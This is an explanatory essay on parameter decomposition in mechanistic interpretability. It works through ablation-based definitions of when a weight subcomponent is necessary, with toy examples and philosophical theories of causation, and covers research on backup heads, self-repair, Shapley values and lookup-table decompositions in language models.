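# When is a piece of a neural network's weights necessary? Ablation-based definitions in parameter decomposition

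## Weights, subcomponents and what it means to remove one

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, so they come with no explanation. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out the algorithm a network runs by studying its trained weights. Parameter decomposition, one approach in this field, splits the weights into many small pieces and is used to find which pieces the network needs for each input. The usual test is to remove, or ablate, a piece and see whether the output changes.

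Most earlier decomposition methods worked on activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares this to studying a program through its runtime variables without reading its source code. Parameter decomposition works on the network's weights, which correspond to the source code in this analogy.

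### Splitting a weight matrix

A network's activations are vectors, or lists of numbers. A weight matrix $W$ is a table of weights that turns one activation vector $x$ into another, $Wx$. Each entry of $Wx$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, with the weights taken from one row of $W$. Between matrices, the network applies nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero.

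The simplest kind of nonzero matrix is a rank-one matrix, the outer product $UV^\top$ of two vectors. Applied to an input it gives

$$UV^\top x = U\,(V\cdot x).$$

The inner product $V\cdot x$ is a single number that measures how far $x$ points along $V$, and the output is always the same vector $U$, scaled by that number. Parameter decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of such terms,

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c V_c^\top,$$

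and each term is a subcomponent.

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it, and it never exceeds the number of rows or columns. Standard techniques such as singular value decomposition use only that many rank-one matrices. Parameter decomposition allows more because a network can represent more features of its input than it has dimensions, by giving the features overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and it works as long as few features are present at once.

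*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy network that compresses five input features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its 2×5 weight matrix has rank two, so singular value decomposition can find at most two pieces. But the natural pieces are the five columns, since each column matters only when its own feature is present. If only feature 3 is present, replacing the whole matrix with column 3 alone changes the output only slightly, and it changes at all because the five directions overlap. For example, if the directions are unit vectors forming a regular pentagon, neighbours have an inner product of cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and the network's ReLU has to remove that interference.

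A decomposition can split a matrix into more subcomponents than its rank, but it doesn't have to. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) allotted 38,912 subcomponents to the 24 weight matrices they decomposed in a language model of 67 million parameters, and only about 10,000 stayed in use. Given the model's dimensions, each matrix has rank at most 768, so the ranks can total up to 18,432. The number of subcomponents in use is below that maximum, though a particular matrix may still have more in use than its rank.

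### Removing one subcomponent: a 2×2 example

The numbers here are made up so that one can check them by hand. Let $U_1=(2,1)$, $V_1=(1,1)$, $U_2=(1,-1)$ and $V_2=(1,-1)$. Then

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{U_1V_1^\top}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{U_2V_2^\top}.$$

Ablating subcomponent 2 leaves only the first matrix on the right. All four entries of $W$ change. What happens to the output depends on the input:

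| Input $x$ | $V_2\cdot x$ | Output of $W$ | Output without subcomponent 2 | Same after a ReLU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | (4, 2) | (4, 2) | yes |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (3, 0) | (2, 1) | no |
| (−1, −2) | 1 | (−5, −4) | (−6, −3) | yes, both give (0, 0) |

The input (1, 1) is orthogonal to $V_2$, so subcomponent 2 contributes nothing and removing it doesn't change the output. On (1, 0), removing it subtracts $U_2(V_2\cdot x)=(1,-1)$ from the output. On (−1, −2), removing it subtracts the same vector from the matrix's output, but a ReLU placed after the matrix gives zeros with or without the subcomponent, so the removal doesn't affect the rest of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues give these same two reasons why a network may not use some of its parameters on an input: the activations are orthogonal to the directions that the parameters pick out, or a ReLU neuron downstream stays at zero.

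Whether the network needs subcomponent 2 therefore depends on the input. We would expect the same of stored knowledge. Braun and colleagues imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in one particular direction of its weights. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output on inputs that require the fact, but on other inputs it should be possible to set that part of the weights to zero without affecting the output. For a language model, the methods determine which subcomponents are necessary separately at each position in the text.

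The third row of the table also shows why the comparison has to use the whole network's final output rather than the output of the one matrix. A language model's final output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the usual measure of the difference between two such outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence of a distribution $Q$ from a distribution $P$ is $\sum_i P_i\log(P_i/Q_i)$, where $i$ ranges over all tokens. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows without limit as the probability under $Q$ of a token that is likely under $P$ approaches zero.

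One piece of bookkeeping remains. The $\approx$ in the decomposition formula means that the subcomponents may not quite add up to $W$. Bushnaq and colleagues collect whatever is left over in a Delta-component, one per matrix:

$$\Delta = W-\sum_c U_cV_c^\top.$$

The Delta-component makes the sum exact by construction. It can have a rank above one, so it could in principle contain complicated computations. To prevent this, the method treats it as removable on every input. Suppose a decomposition of the 2×2 matrix had found only the first subcomponent. Then $\Delta$ would be the second matrix, and removing it on the input (1, 0) would make the output wrong. Training therefore pushes anything that matters to the output out of $\Delta$ and into the subcomponents, and an extra penalty keeps $\Delta$ small.

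This worked well but not perfectly in the language model. Removing the Delta-components while keeping every subcomponent raised the model's average error in predicting unseen text (its cross-entropy loss) from 2.71 to 2.72. The original model had reached 2.72 after about 82% of its training compute, so the Delta-components do contribute something to its performance.

### What the pieces should be like

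A matrix splits into rank-one pieces in endlessly many ways, and most of them tell a researcher nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore set four aims for a decomposition:

- It should be parameter-faithful, meaning that the pieces add up to the original weights.
- It should be minimal: on any one input, the network should need as few pieces as possible.
- It should be mechanistically faithful. Any selection of pieces that includes the needed ones should reproduce the output, whatever happens to the rest.
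- It should be simple, with as little computational machinery as possible in each piece.

A decomposition has to meet all the aims together. Treating the whole network as a single piece reproduces the parameters exactly and leaves no other pieces whose ablation could change the output, but that piece is as complex as a piece can be. Braun and colleagues make a similar point about describing a network neuron by neuron. That description is entirely accurate, but it is longer than necessary, and individual neurons take part in several unrelated computations.

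Each subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix, but a mechanism such as the blue-sky fact may be spread over several layers. The full plan is therefore to group subcomponents that tend to be necessary together into components, each of which counts as one mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues found that single subcomponents in their language model were usually interpretable already, and they seldom used the groups. For most purposes, researchers therefore classify single subcomponents as necessary or unnecessary.

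### From attribution to ablation

The first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), came from Braun and colleagues in January 2025. Its pieces were whole components, each as large as the network itself. It had three stated aims: faithfulness to the parameters, minimality and simplicity. (Mechanistic faithfulness was not yet on the list, although an appendix already contained a demand much like it.)

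APD did not decide by ablation which components an input needed. Testing every combination of ablations takes one run of the network per combination, and with 100 components that comes to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, runs for a single input. So APD estimated the effect of each ablation from gradients. A gradient measures how fast an output changes as one nudges a weight. For a component with entries $P_{c,i}$ in a network with $d$ outputs $f_o$ and weights $\theta_i$, the attribution is

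$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i \frac{\partial f_o(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum extrapolates linearly from the slope of the output at the current weights, as if that slope stayed constant until the component was removed. APD then ranked the components by attribution, ran the network with only the top $k$, and trained those to reproduce the original output.

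Straight-line extrapolation fails wherever the output is flat near the current weights and steep further away. The standard case is a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and saturates when one score is far ahead. In an illustrative example with two options, one component alone gives the first option a lead of 10 points, and so a probability of 0.99995. The gradient estimate for removing that component is a change of about 0.0005, but actually removing it eliminates the lead and lowers the probability to 0.5. The estimate is too small by a factor of roughly 1,100, so the component that determines the answer could rank below components that barely affect it. Braun and colleagues knew of this weakness and listed better attributions among the things APD needed.

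The choice of $k$ also caused problems. With a fixed $k$, the method counts $k$ components as active whether or not the input needs that many. In one experiment, Braun and colleagues decomposed a toy network that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, where each input uses one function on average. They first allowed 1.28 active components per input, averaged over a batch of 256, so that a batch would almost never need more components than the allowance permitted. With this surplus, APD spread some functions over several components. When they cut the allowance to 1, more components handled two functions each. These problems arose even though the right number was known in advance, which it would not be for a language model.

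*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) introduced a second method, SPD, which drops APD's attributions and fixed $k$. It replaces APD's network-sized components with rank-one subcomponents, which take far less memory, and defines a subcomponent's importance on an input as the extent to which it cannot be ablated on that input. A small auxiliary network predicts this importance, and training checks the predictions by performing random ablations and comparing outputs. The number of necessary subcomponents can differ between inputs. Goodfire compares the procedure to Jenga, in which players remove blocks while keeping the tower standing.

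The argument for using ablations instead of gradient attributions is that attribution errors do not average out. If the wrong components are selected for an input, training then shapes those components to perform the computation, and the error becomes part of the decomposition. An ablation at least measures the quantity that the definition is about.

The results favour SPD. In the toy network with five features, the columns APD recovered averaged 0.893 of their true length, against 0.993 for SPD. In the network with 100 functions, APD had split the output matrix into about 100 pieces, one for each function, while SPD found a single block of rank 50 that the network uses on every input; the SPD paper attributes APD's result to a badly chosen $k$. SPD also dropped APD's simplicity penalty, which tends to shrink the pieces, and let every subcomponent learn from every input. Bushnaq and colleagues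 offer all of these as hypotheses about why SPD does better, but comparing two whole methods doesn't show how much of the gain comes from ablation itself.

The third method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), followed in April 2026 and produced the language-model figures above. It keeps SPD's definition of importance and adds ablations that an optimizer picks to do as much damage as possible. VPD still uses gradient attribution, but only to trace how strongly one subcomponent influences another, and the VPD paper repeats the warning about saturated softmaxes for that use.

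### The definition in one sentence

A subcomponent is necessary on a given input if it cannot be ablated without changing the model's output on that input. Bushnaq and colleagues define the term in nearly these words, and two phrases in the definition need clarifying.

"Cannot be ablated" leaves open whether the subcomponent is removed alone or together with others, and whether it is removed entirely or only in part. "Without changing the output" is also imprecise, because almost any removal in a real network changes the output by some amount. In the 2×2 example with input (1, 0.99), removing subcomponent 2 shifts the output by (−0.01, 0.01), and the definition doesn't specify whether a shift that small makes the subcomponent necessary.

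## Removing one part at a time, and the problem of redundancy

The simplest way to find out whether a part "cannot be ablated" is to remove it, keep all the other parts, and compare the outputs. This is the single-removal test. Let $N$ be the set of all parts and $f(x;S)$ the output on input $x$ when the network keeps only the parts in $S$. Part $i$ is necessary on $x$ if

$$D\big(f(x;N),\,f(x;N\setminus\{i\})\big)>\varepsilon,$$

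where $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, for instance by KL divergence, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference one is prepared to ignore. The test is cheap: it takes one run of the network per part, plus one run of the intact network.

The argument for it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A cause makes a difference. Without it, the effect would not have occurred.
2. Removing a part shows what the network would have done without it.
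3. So a part whose removal changes nothing did not cause the output, and an explanation of the output can leave it out.

The second premise looks safer here than in most sciences, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same input with one part removed. If the output changes, the part made a difference. Redundancy makes an unchanged output harder to interpret, because another part may do the same job.

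### An OR and a majority vote

Suppose two parts, A and B, contribute $a$ and $b$ to a sum, where each contribution is 1 if the network keeps the part and 0 if it doesn't. If later layers compute $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$, the output is 1 whenever at least one part is present, which is a logical OR. With a third part C, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c-1))$ is 1 whenever at least two of the three are present, which is a majority vote. For comparison, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ is a logical AND.

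| Function | Nothing removed | Any one removed | Any two removed | All three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR of two parts | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Majority of three parts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND of two parts | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

By the single-removal test, both parts of the AND are necessary, and no part of the OR or the majority is. Removing any one part of the OR or the majority leaves its output at 1, but removing all of its parts changes the output to 0.

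An obvious fix is to remove parts one at a time and undo any removal that changes the output. On the OR, this procedure removes A and must then keep B, but it would keep A if it tested B first. The set it finds is sufficient, but depends on the order of testing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes this failure in a toy transformer with two attention heads (units that copy information from one position in the text to another). When the two heads feed an OR, a greedy search based on removals recovers only one of the two connections, as does a method that learns which connections to mask.

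The opposite test starts with every part removed and restores one at a time. Restoring either A or B alone takes the OR from 0 to 1, so this test identifies both. But it misses the parts of the AND, because restoring either one alone leaves the output at 0, and in the toy transformer the two search methods again found only one of the two connections. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, therefore recommends combining the two directions. This works for the OR and the AND but not for the majority vote, where removing one of the three parts leaves the output at 1 and restoring only one leaves it at 0. Neither test would identify any of the three parts, although together they determine the output completely.

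### What philosophers have tried

The first premise is the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973. In Mueller's summary, an event E depends causally on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. The standard problem for the theory is overdetermination. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it, then the shattering depends on neither throw, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke the bottle. In the same way, the output of the OR depends on the pair but not on A or B individually.

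In a second version, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. Philosophers call this preemption. Most people would say that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's didn't, but the shattering still doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, since Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown hers.

Lewis later treated dependence as sufficient for causation but not necessary, and counted C as a cause of E if a chain of dependences leads from C to E. This helps with some kinds of preemption. If Billy holds back because he sees Suzy throw, then once her rock is in the air, the shattering depends on the rock, and the rock depends on Suzy. Chains don't help with the OR. Removing A lowers the sum from 2 to 1, but the output is the same for both sums, so the last dependence in the chain is missing. The definition also counts some events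 as causes when they don't seem to be. Mueller repeats a well-known example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker lives. Each event depends on the one before, so the boulder counts as a cause of the hiker's survival, which seems wrong.

In 1965, J. L. Mackie proposed a different approach, in which a cause is usually an *insufficient* but *non-redundant* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*, or INUS for short. Suppose a short circuit starts a house fire. The short circuit isn't enough by itself, but it is enough together with flammable material nearby and the absence of a sprinkler, and those two conditions wouldn't be enough without it. Other combinations could also have burned the house down. The majority vote fits this definition, because A is not enough alone but is enough with either B or C. In the OR, A plus working later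 layers is a sufficient condition, and A is a non-redundant part of it. The same is true of B, so both count as causes, which seems right.

The INUS account handles preemption poorly. Billy's throw also belongs to a sufficient condition for the bottle breaking (he throws, and the bottle would be in his rock's path if Suzy didn't throw), and it is hard to rule out his throw as a cause without appealing to what actually happened. On a simple reading of the account, an idle backup in a network would count as a cause of an output it contributed nothing to.

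The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept Lewis's idea of dependence but allowed the background to change. Their definition fixes some of the other variables and tests whether the effect then depends on the candidate cause. In their early versions, from 2001 and 2005, the fixed variables can take values they didn't actually have. In the OR, the output depends on A once B is fixed at 0. The definition also requires that, with the candidate cause in place, the effect persists even if only some of the fixed variables take their new values. This prevents the changed background from accounting for the difference in the effect. The output is 1 with A present whether B is 0 or 1, so A passes, and by symmetry B does too. *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024) explains that Halpern calls the two requirements the necessity condition and the sufficiency condition.

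Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed the rule so that fixed variables have to keep their actual values. In the OR, B's actual value is 1, and removing A while B is fixed at 1 changes nothing, so A is not a cause by itself. A and B together are a cause, because removing both gives 0 and removing only one does not. In the majority vote, any two of the three parts form a cause. The definition therefore identifies sets of parts as causes, and a single part can only be a member of such a set. There is no consensus on which version to use. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, arrives at twelve formal definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's.

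The 2015 version handles preemption better. Suppose a primary part P produces the output, and a backup Q contributes 0 as long as P is working. If we hold Q's contribution at its actual value of 0 and remove P, the output falls to 0, so P counts as a cause, even though removing P without fixing Q changes nothing. We can run this experiment on a network by removing P and freezing the other parts at their activations from the intact run.

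Without the freezing, we can't distinguish preemption from the OR by removing any combination of parts, because in both cases the output changes only if both parts are removed. The cases differ in what the second part contributes while the first is still working.

### Backup heads and self-repair

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) found the best-known example by accident. It studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. The paper measured success by the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the two names, which averaged 3.56. It traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, in which three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output.

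To check for copies they had missed, Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to write the name, and they labelled the eight with the largest effect "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight already resembled name movers and the rest behaved in various other ways. This is a bigger problem for the single-removal test than the toy OR is, because even removing the whole group of main parts barely changed the output.

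They found a clearer case in the MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention. The model remained good at the task when any one of these layers except the first was removed, but it could not do the task when all the layers after the first were removed together.

Wang and colleagues responded by testing heads against altered backgrounds, much as in the early Halpern-Pearl definition. A head $v$ belongs in the circuit $C$ if there is some set $K$ of other heads such that, once $K is removed, removing $v$ as well noticeably changes the circuit's performance. Every head in their circuit passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. They also tested whether the circuit was complete, meaning that for every set $K$ the circuit without $K$ should perform like the full model without $K$. The circuit failed this test. A greedy search found sets where the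 two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so their account still missed some of the redundancy.

They guessed that the backups came from dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and so trains a network to tolerate damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that dropout can't be the general explanation. Their model, a 7-billion-parameter relative of DeepMind's Chinchilla, was trained without it. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. For each removal they compared the layer's direct effect, which is what it adds to the score of the top answer when all other layers stay fixed, with its total effect, which is the change in that score when later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers the total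 effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer can also disrupt later ones. In the middle layers, later changes restored about 70% of the lost score. Some of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before, and some from late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's score and now lowered it less.

Those experiments removed whole layers and used a single kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads on general text, including a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair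 in many late-layer heads across several model families. It was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token, but sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head.

Part of the compensation for a removed head comes from LayerNorm rather than from backups. Before producing its output, a language model divides its final activation vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division makes every remaining contribution larger. If the right token had an illustrative score of 15 and the length shrank by a factor of 1.02, the rescaling alone would add 0.3, enough to offset the loss of a head that contributed 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they regard the figure as rough.

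They also point out that partial repair does limited harm if the goal is only to sort parts into important and unimportant, because a few heads matter far more than the rest and still stand out after losing a good fraction of their measured effect. This is a fair point about the top-ranked heads, but borderline parts can still be missorted, as can important parts on narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete, as with the name movers. Rushing and Nanda leave open whether to call a perfectly repaired part irrelevant, or important but compensated for.

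Mueller classifies both the backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. He also writes that several causes of the same output usually add up, so each has a measurable effect, and that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The pure OR therefore seems to be a limiting case, but saturation is enough to produce an approximate OR. If two neurons each drive a third close to its maximum, removing either one makes only a small difference, which a researcher who applies a threshold will count as no effect.

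### What the "repair" consists of

Work from 2026 has improved the search for backups and also cast doubt on what they are. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, start from a set $\mathcal S$ of known primary parts and score every other part $u$ by how much its effect grows after $\mathcal S$ is gone:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(\mathcal S)=\mathcal E(\delta z_{u\mid\mathcal S})-\mathcal E(\delta z_u).$$

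Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in the model's output scores when $u$ is removed from the intact model, $\delta z_{u\mid\mathcal S}$ is the change when $\mathcal S$ is already missing, and $\mathcal E$ measures the size of a change. In the toy OR with $\mathcal S=\{A\}$, removing B changes nothing in the intact model but lowers the output by 1 once A is gone, so B gets a positive score. An irrelevant part gets 0. Gong and colleagues prove that no score computed for one part at a time in the intact model can always tell a backup from an irrelevant part, whether it uses the part's activation, its gradient or its single-removal effect, because a perfectly dormant backup and a useless part can have the same values for all three.

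On the GPT-2 small task, they set the outputs of the three name movers to zero, which lowered the logit difference by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects added together. They then ranked the 141 other heads. The chance that a documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head was 0.941 with their score and 0.665 with the best score from the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 0.40, so damage alone doesn't explain the ranking. They also removed the name movers while freezing the recovered heads at their original outputs, and performance dropped sharply. This is close to the 2015 Halpern-Pearl test for causes, which the name movers pass. The main limitation is that someone has to supply $\mathcal S$. For a new behaviour,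 nobody knows the primary parts in advance, and the single-removal test may miss them.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They propose that the parts that seem to compensate were already opposing the removed part in the intact model, and that removal just ends the opposition. An ordinary ablation can't settle this, since it compares only two settings, present and absent. Ahmad and colleagues varied the setting continuously. In four language models judging statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then turned the true-or-false signal in those neurons down from normal (+1) through none (0) to that of the opposite statement (−1), and measured what later parts contributed at each level $\lambda$. A backup that switches on should stay flat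 and then rise. They found roughly straight lines,

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what part $r$ contributes without the signal and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it follows or opposes the signal. Of 81 later directions they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach fitted the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

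The difference between a counterweight and a backup matters for judging necessity. Suppose P adds 1 to a score and a counterweight responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing P also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Nothing here could replace P, so the single-removal test correctly identifies P as necessary but understates its effect. If P had a real backup, the test could fail to detect its effect at all.

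Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found independent support for standing opposition. They compared what successive layers write when nothing has been removed. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 would mean unrelated directions and −1 exact opposites). But GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backup heads of GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues' evidence for their own account is also narrower than their title suggests. They chose the 81 directions because the weights linked them to words for truth and falsity, and the straight lines hold only within the normal range of the signal. "Self-repair" probably covers a mixture of counterweights, rescaling and real substitutes, in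 proportions nobody has measured for language models in general. None of these experiments removed the subcomponents of a parameter decomposition, but they do show that a small effect from removing one part is weak evidence that the part is doing little.

### Averaging over backgrounds: the Shapley value

If a part's effect depends on which other parts are present, one can average over all the possibilities. The Shapley value, from game theory, does this. Originally a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members, it adds the parts one at a time in every possible order and averages how much the output changes when part $i$ arrives. With $n$ parts and $v(S)$ for the output with only the parts in $S$, this gives

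$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

For the OR there are two orders. If A comes first, it takes the output from 0 to 1. If it comes second, the output is already 1 and A adds nothing:

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac12.$$

B also gets one half. In the majority vote, A changes the output only if exactly one other part is already present. The two such backgrounds, {B} and {C}, each have weight $\frac{1!\,1!}{3!}=\frac16$, so $\phi_A=\frac13$. In both cases the shares add up to 1, the difference between the full network and the empty one. Every part that the output relies on gets a nonzero share in these examples, whereas single removal gave all of them zero.

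Biologists had the same problem and adopted the idea well before researchers applied it to language models. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, note that most studies of genes and neurons knocked out one element at a time and often saw little effect. Keinan et al. (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, introduced a method that estimates Shapley values from experiments with several lesions at once. They tried it on a neurophysiological model and on data from reversible deactivation of brain regions. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to artificial networks as large as Mixtral-8×7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters by their count. An exact calculation needs the output for all $2^n$ sets of $n$ parts, so large networks require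 sampling. Even one random order of 10,000 subcomponents takes 10,000 runs for one input.

The Shapley value answers a question about credit: how much of the output to assign to each part. It doesn't say what an explanation can leave out. The AND shows why. There, A adds nothing if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=\tfrac12,$$

the same as in the OR. Yet one can drop either part of the OR and keep the output, and one can't drop either part of the AND. The shares are also the same for preemption as for the OR, because the two have the same table of removals. An idle backup therefore gets half the credit for an output it did nothing to produce.

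Deciding what to leave out requires judging sets of parts together. In the OR example, either A or B is enough, so A is dispensable only as long as B stays, and a score for A alone can't show that. The any-combination test, which VPD's adversarial ablations approximate, evaluates the left-out parts as a set by checking whether the output is preserved when every possible combination of them is removed.

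## Removing parts in any combination

To check whether a set of parts $S$ explains the output on an input $x$, one can remove everything outside $S$ at once and compare outputs. This is the joint-removal test. In the notation used for single removal, $S$ passes if

$$D\big(f(x;N),\,f(x;S)\big)\le\varepsilon .$$

The test requires one run of the network with parts removed and one run of the intact network. APD's training included a version of this test, in which the network ran with only the top $k$ components.

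SPD and VPD aim for something stricter, the any-combination test. Here the output has to stay the same whichever of the other parts the network keeps. If each part is either fully present or fully removed, $S$ passes when

$$D\big(f(x;N),\,f(x;T)\big)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } T \text{ with } S\subseteq T\subseteq N .$$

A set that passes is robustly sufficient. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues also require the output to stay the same when the other parts are removed only partially.

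If $r$ parts lie outside $S$, their masks can be treated as the coordinates of a point in an $r$-dimensional cube, with the original network at the corner where every mask is 1. Joint removal checks the opposite corner, where every mask is 0. Removing the parts one at a time checks the $r$ corners next to the original, where exactly one mask is 0. The any-combination test covers all $2^r$ corners and, with partial removal, the inside of the cube. The corners alone are enough to show how the three tests differ.

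Nobody can check every combination of removals for a real model. In VPD's language model, an average of 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents in use had a causal importance above 0 at any one position in the text. The other 9,767 should be removable in any combination, which makes about $10^{2940}$ combinations for a single position. Both methods therefore only approximate the test, by trying a small number of masks.

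### Parts that cancel

Suppose part A adds 1 to an output and part B subtracts 1, so together they contribute 0. Removing both leaves the contribution at 0, but removing only A changes it to −1 and removing only B changes it to 1. The pair is removable under the joint-removal test but not under the any-combination test. Bushnaq and colleagues use this kind of case to explain the difference, and count both parts as important.

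The reasoning is that A has no effect on the output only because B is there, and vice versa. A researcher who deleted A from the weights because it was described as unimportant would change the output. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found in language models are a partial example of this.

Against this, an explanation that omits both A and B predicts the output correctly and is shorter. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a cancelling pair to make nearly the opposite point. Their example network has three hidden units and computes

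$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+x$$

for $x$ between 0 and 1. A search that removes one unit at a time gets nowhere, because every single removal changes the output. Yet the third unit alone gives the right answer. For them, the search has failed to find a minimal circuit, and the pair is clutter.

Whether a part counts as important also depends on how one groups the parts. If A and B are in the same component, removing it removes both, and the component counts as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that testing subcomponents separately and clustering them afterwards makes the test stricter than it has to be. They don't know whether this causes substantial problems in practice.

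Leaving the pair out seems fine if the only goal is to predict one output on one input. The reason to keep it is that we may also want to edit the weights or use the same parts to explain other inputs.

### A lookup table that passes joint removal

The VPD paper's main argument against relying on joint removal is a decomposition that passes the test and is worthless. One can build it for any network:

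1. For each training input $x_i$, invent a low-rank component $\theta_i$ that gives the right output on $x_i$ when it is the only component present.
2. Give $\theta_i$ an importance of 1 on $x_i$ and 0 on every other input.
3. Add one last component, equal to the original weights minus the sum of all the $\theta_i$, and give it an importance of 0 on every input.

The components add up to the original weights. Only one is needed for each training input, and with all the others removed together, the network's output on that input is exactly the same. But one can construct the $\theta_i$ from just a list of the network's outputs, so they contain no information about how the network computes those outputs, and there is no reason to expect them to work on new inputs.

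The any-combination test catches this in a small made-up case. A network that adds its two input numbers has weights (1, 1). Its training inputs are $p=(1,2)$ and $q=(2,1)$, and both should give 3. Let the parts be $\theta_p=(3,0)$ and $\theta_q=(0,3)$. Subtracting both parts from the weights leaves a remainder of (−2, −2).

| Components present | Total weights | Output on $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta_p$ only | (3, 0) | 3 |
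| $\theta_p$ and $\theta_q$ | (3, 3) | 9 |
| $\theta_p$ and the remainder | (1, −2) | −3 |
| all three | (1, 1) | 3 |

Joint removal checks only the first row, and that row is correct. The decomposition assigned $\theta_q$ an importance of 0 on $p$, so whether $\theta_q$ is present should not matter, but the second row shows that it does. The components also misrepresent the network's algorithm. The component $\theta_p$ triples the first input and ignores the second, so on a new input (1, 1) it gives 3 instead of the correct answer, 2.

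The any-combination test still allows some lookup tables. With $\theta_p=(-1,2)$ and $\theta_q=(2,-1)$, each component gives 3 on its own input and 0 on the other. They sum exactly to the original weights (1, 1), and every combination passes. This works because, with two inputs in two dimensions, a component can respond to one input and not the other. If (1, 1) is added as a third training input, a component for $p$ has to give 0 on both $q$ and (1, 1), and only zero weights do that. A linear layer can't have more non-interfering entries than it has input dimensions. Nonlinear layers loosen this limit, but a language model's training text contains far more inputs than its layers have dimensions, so a complete table should be impossible.

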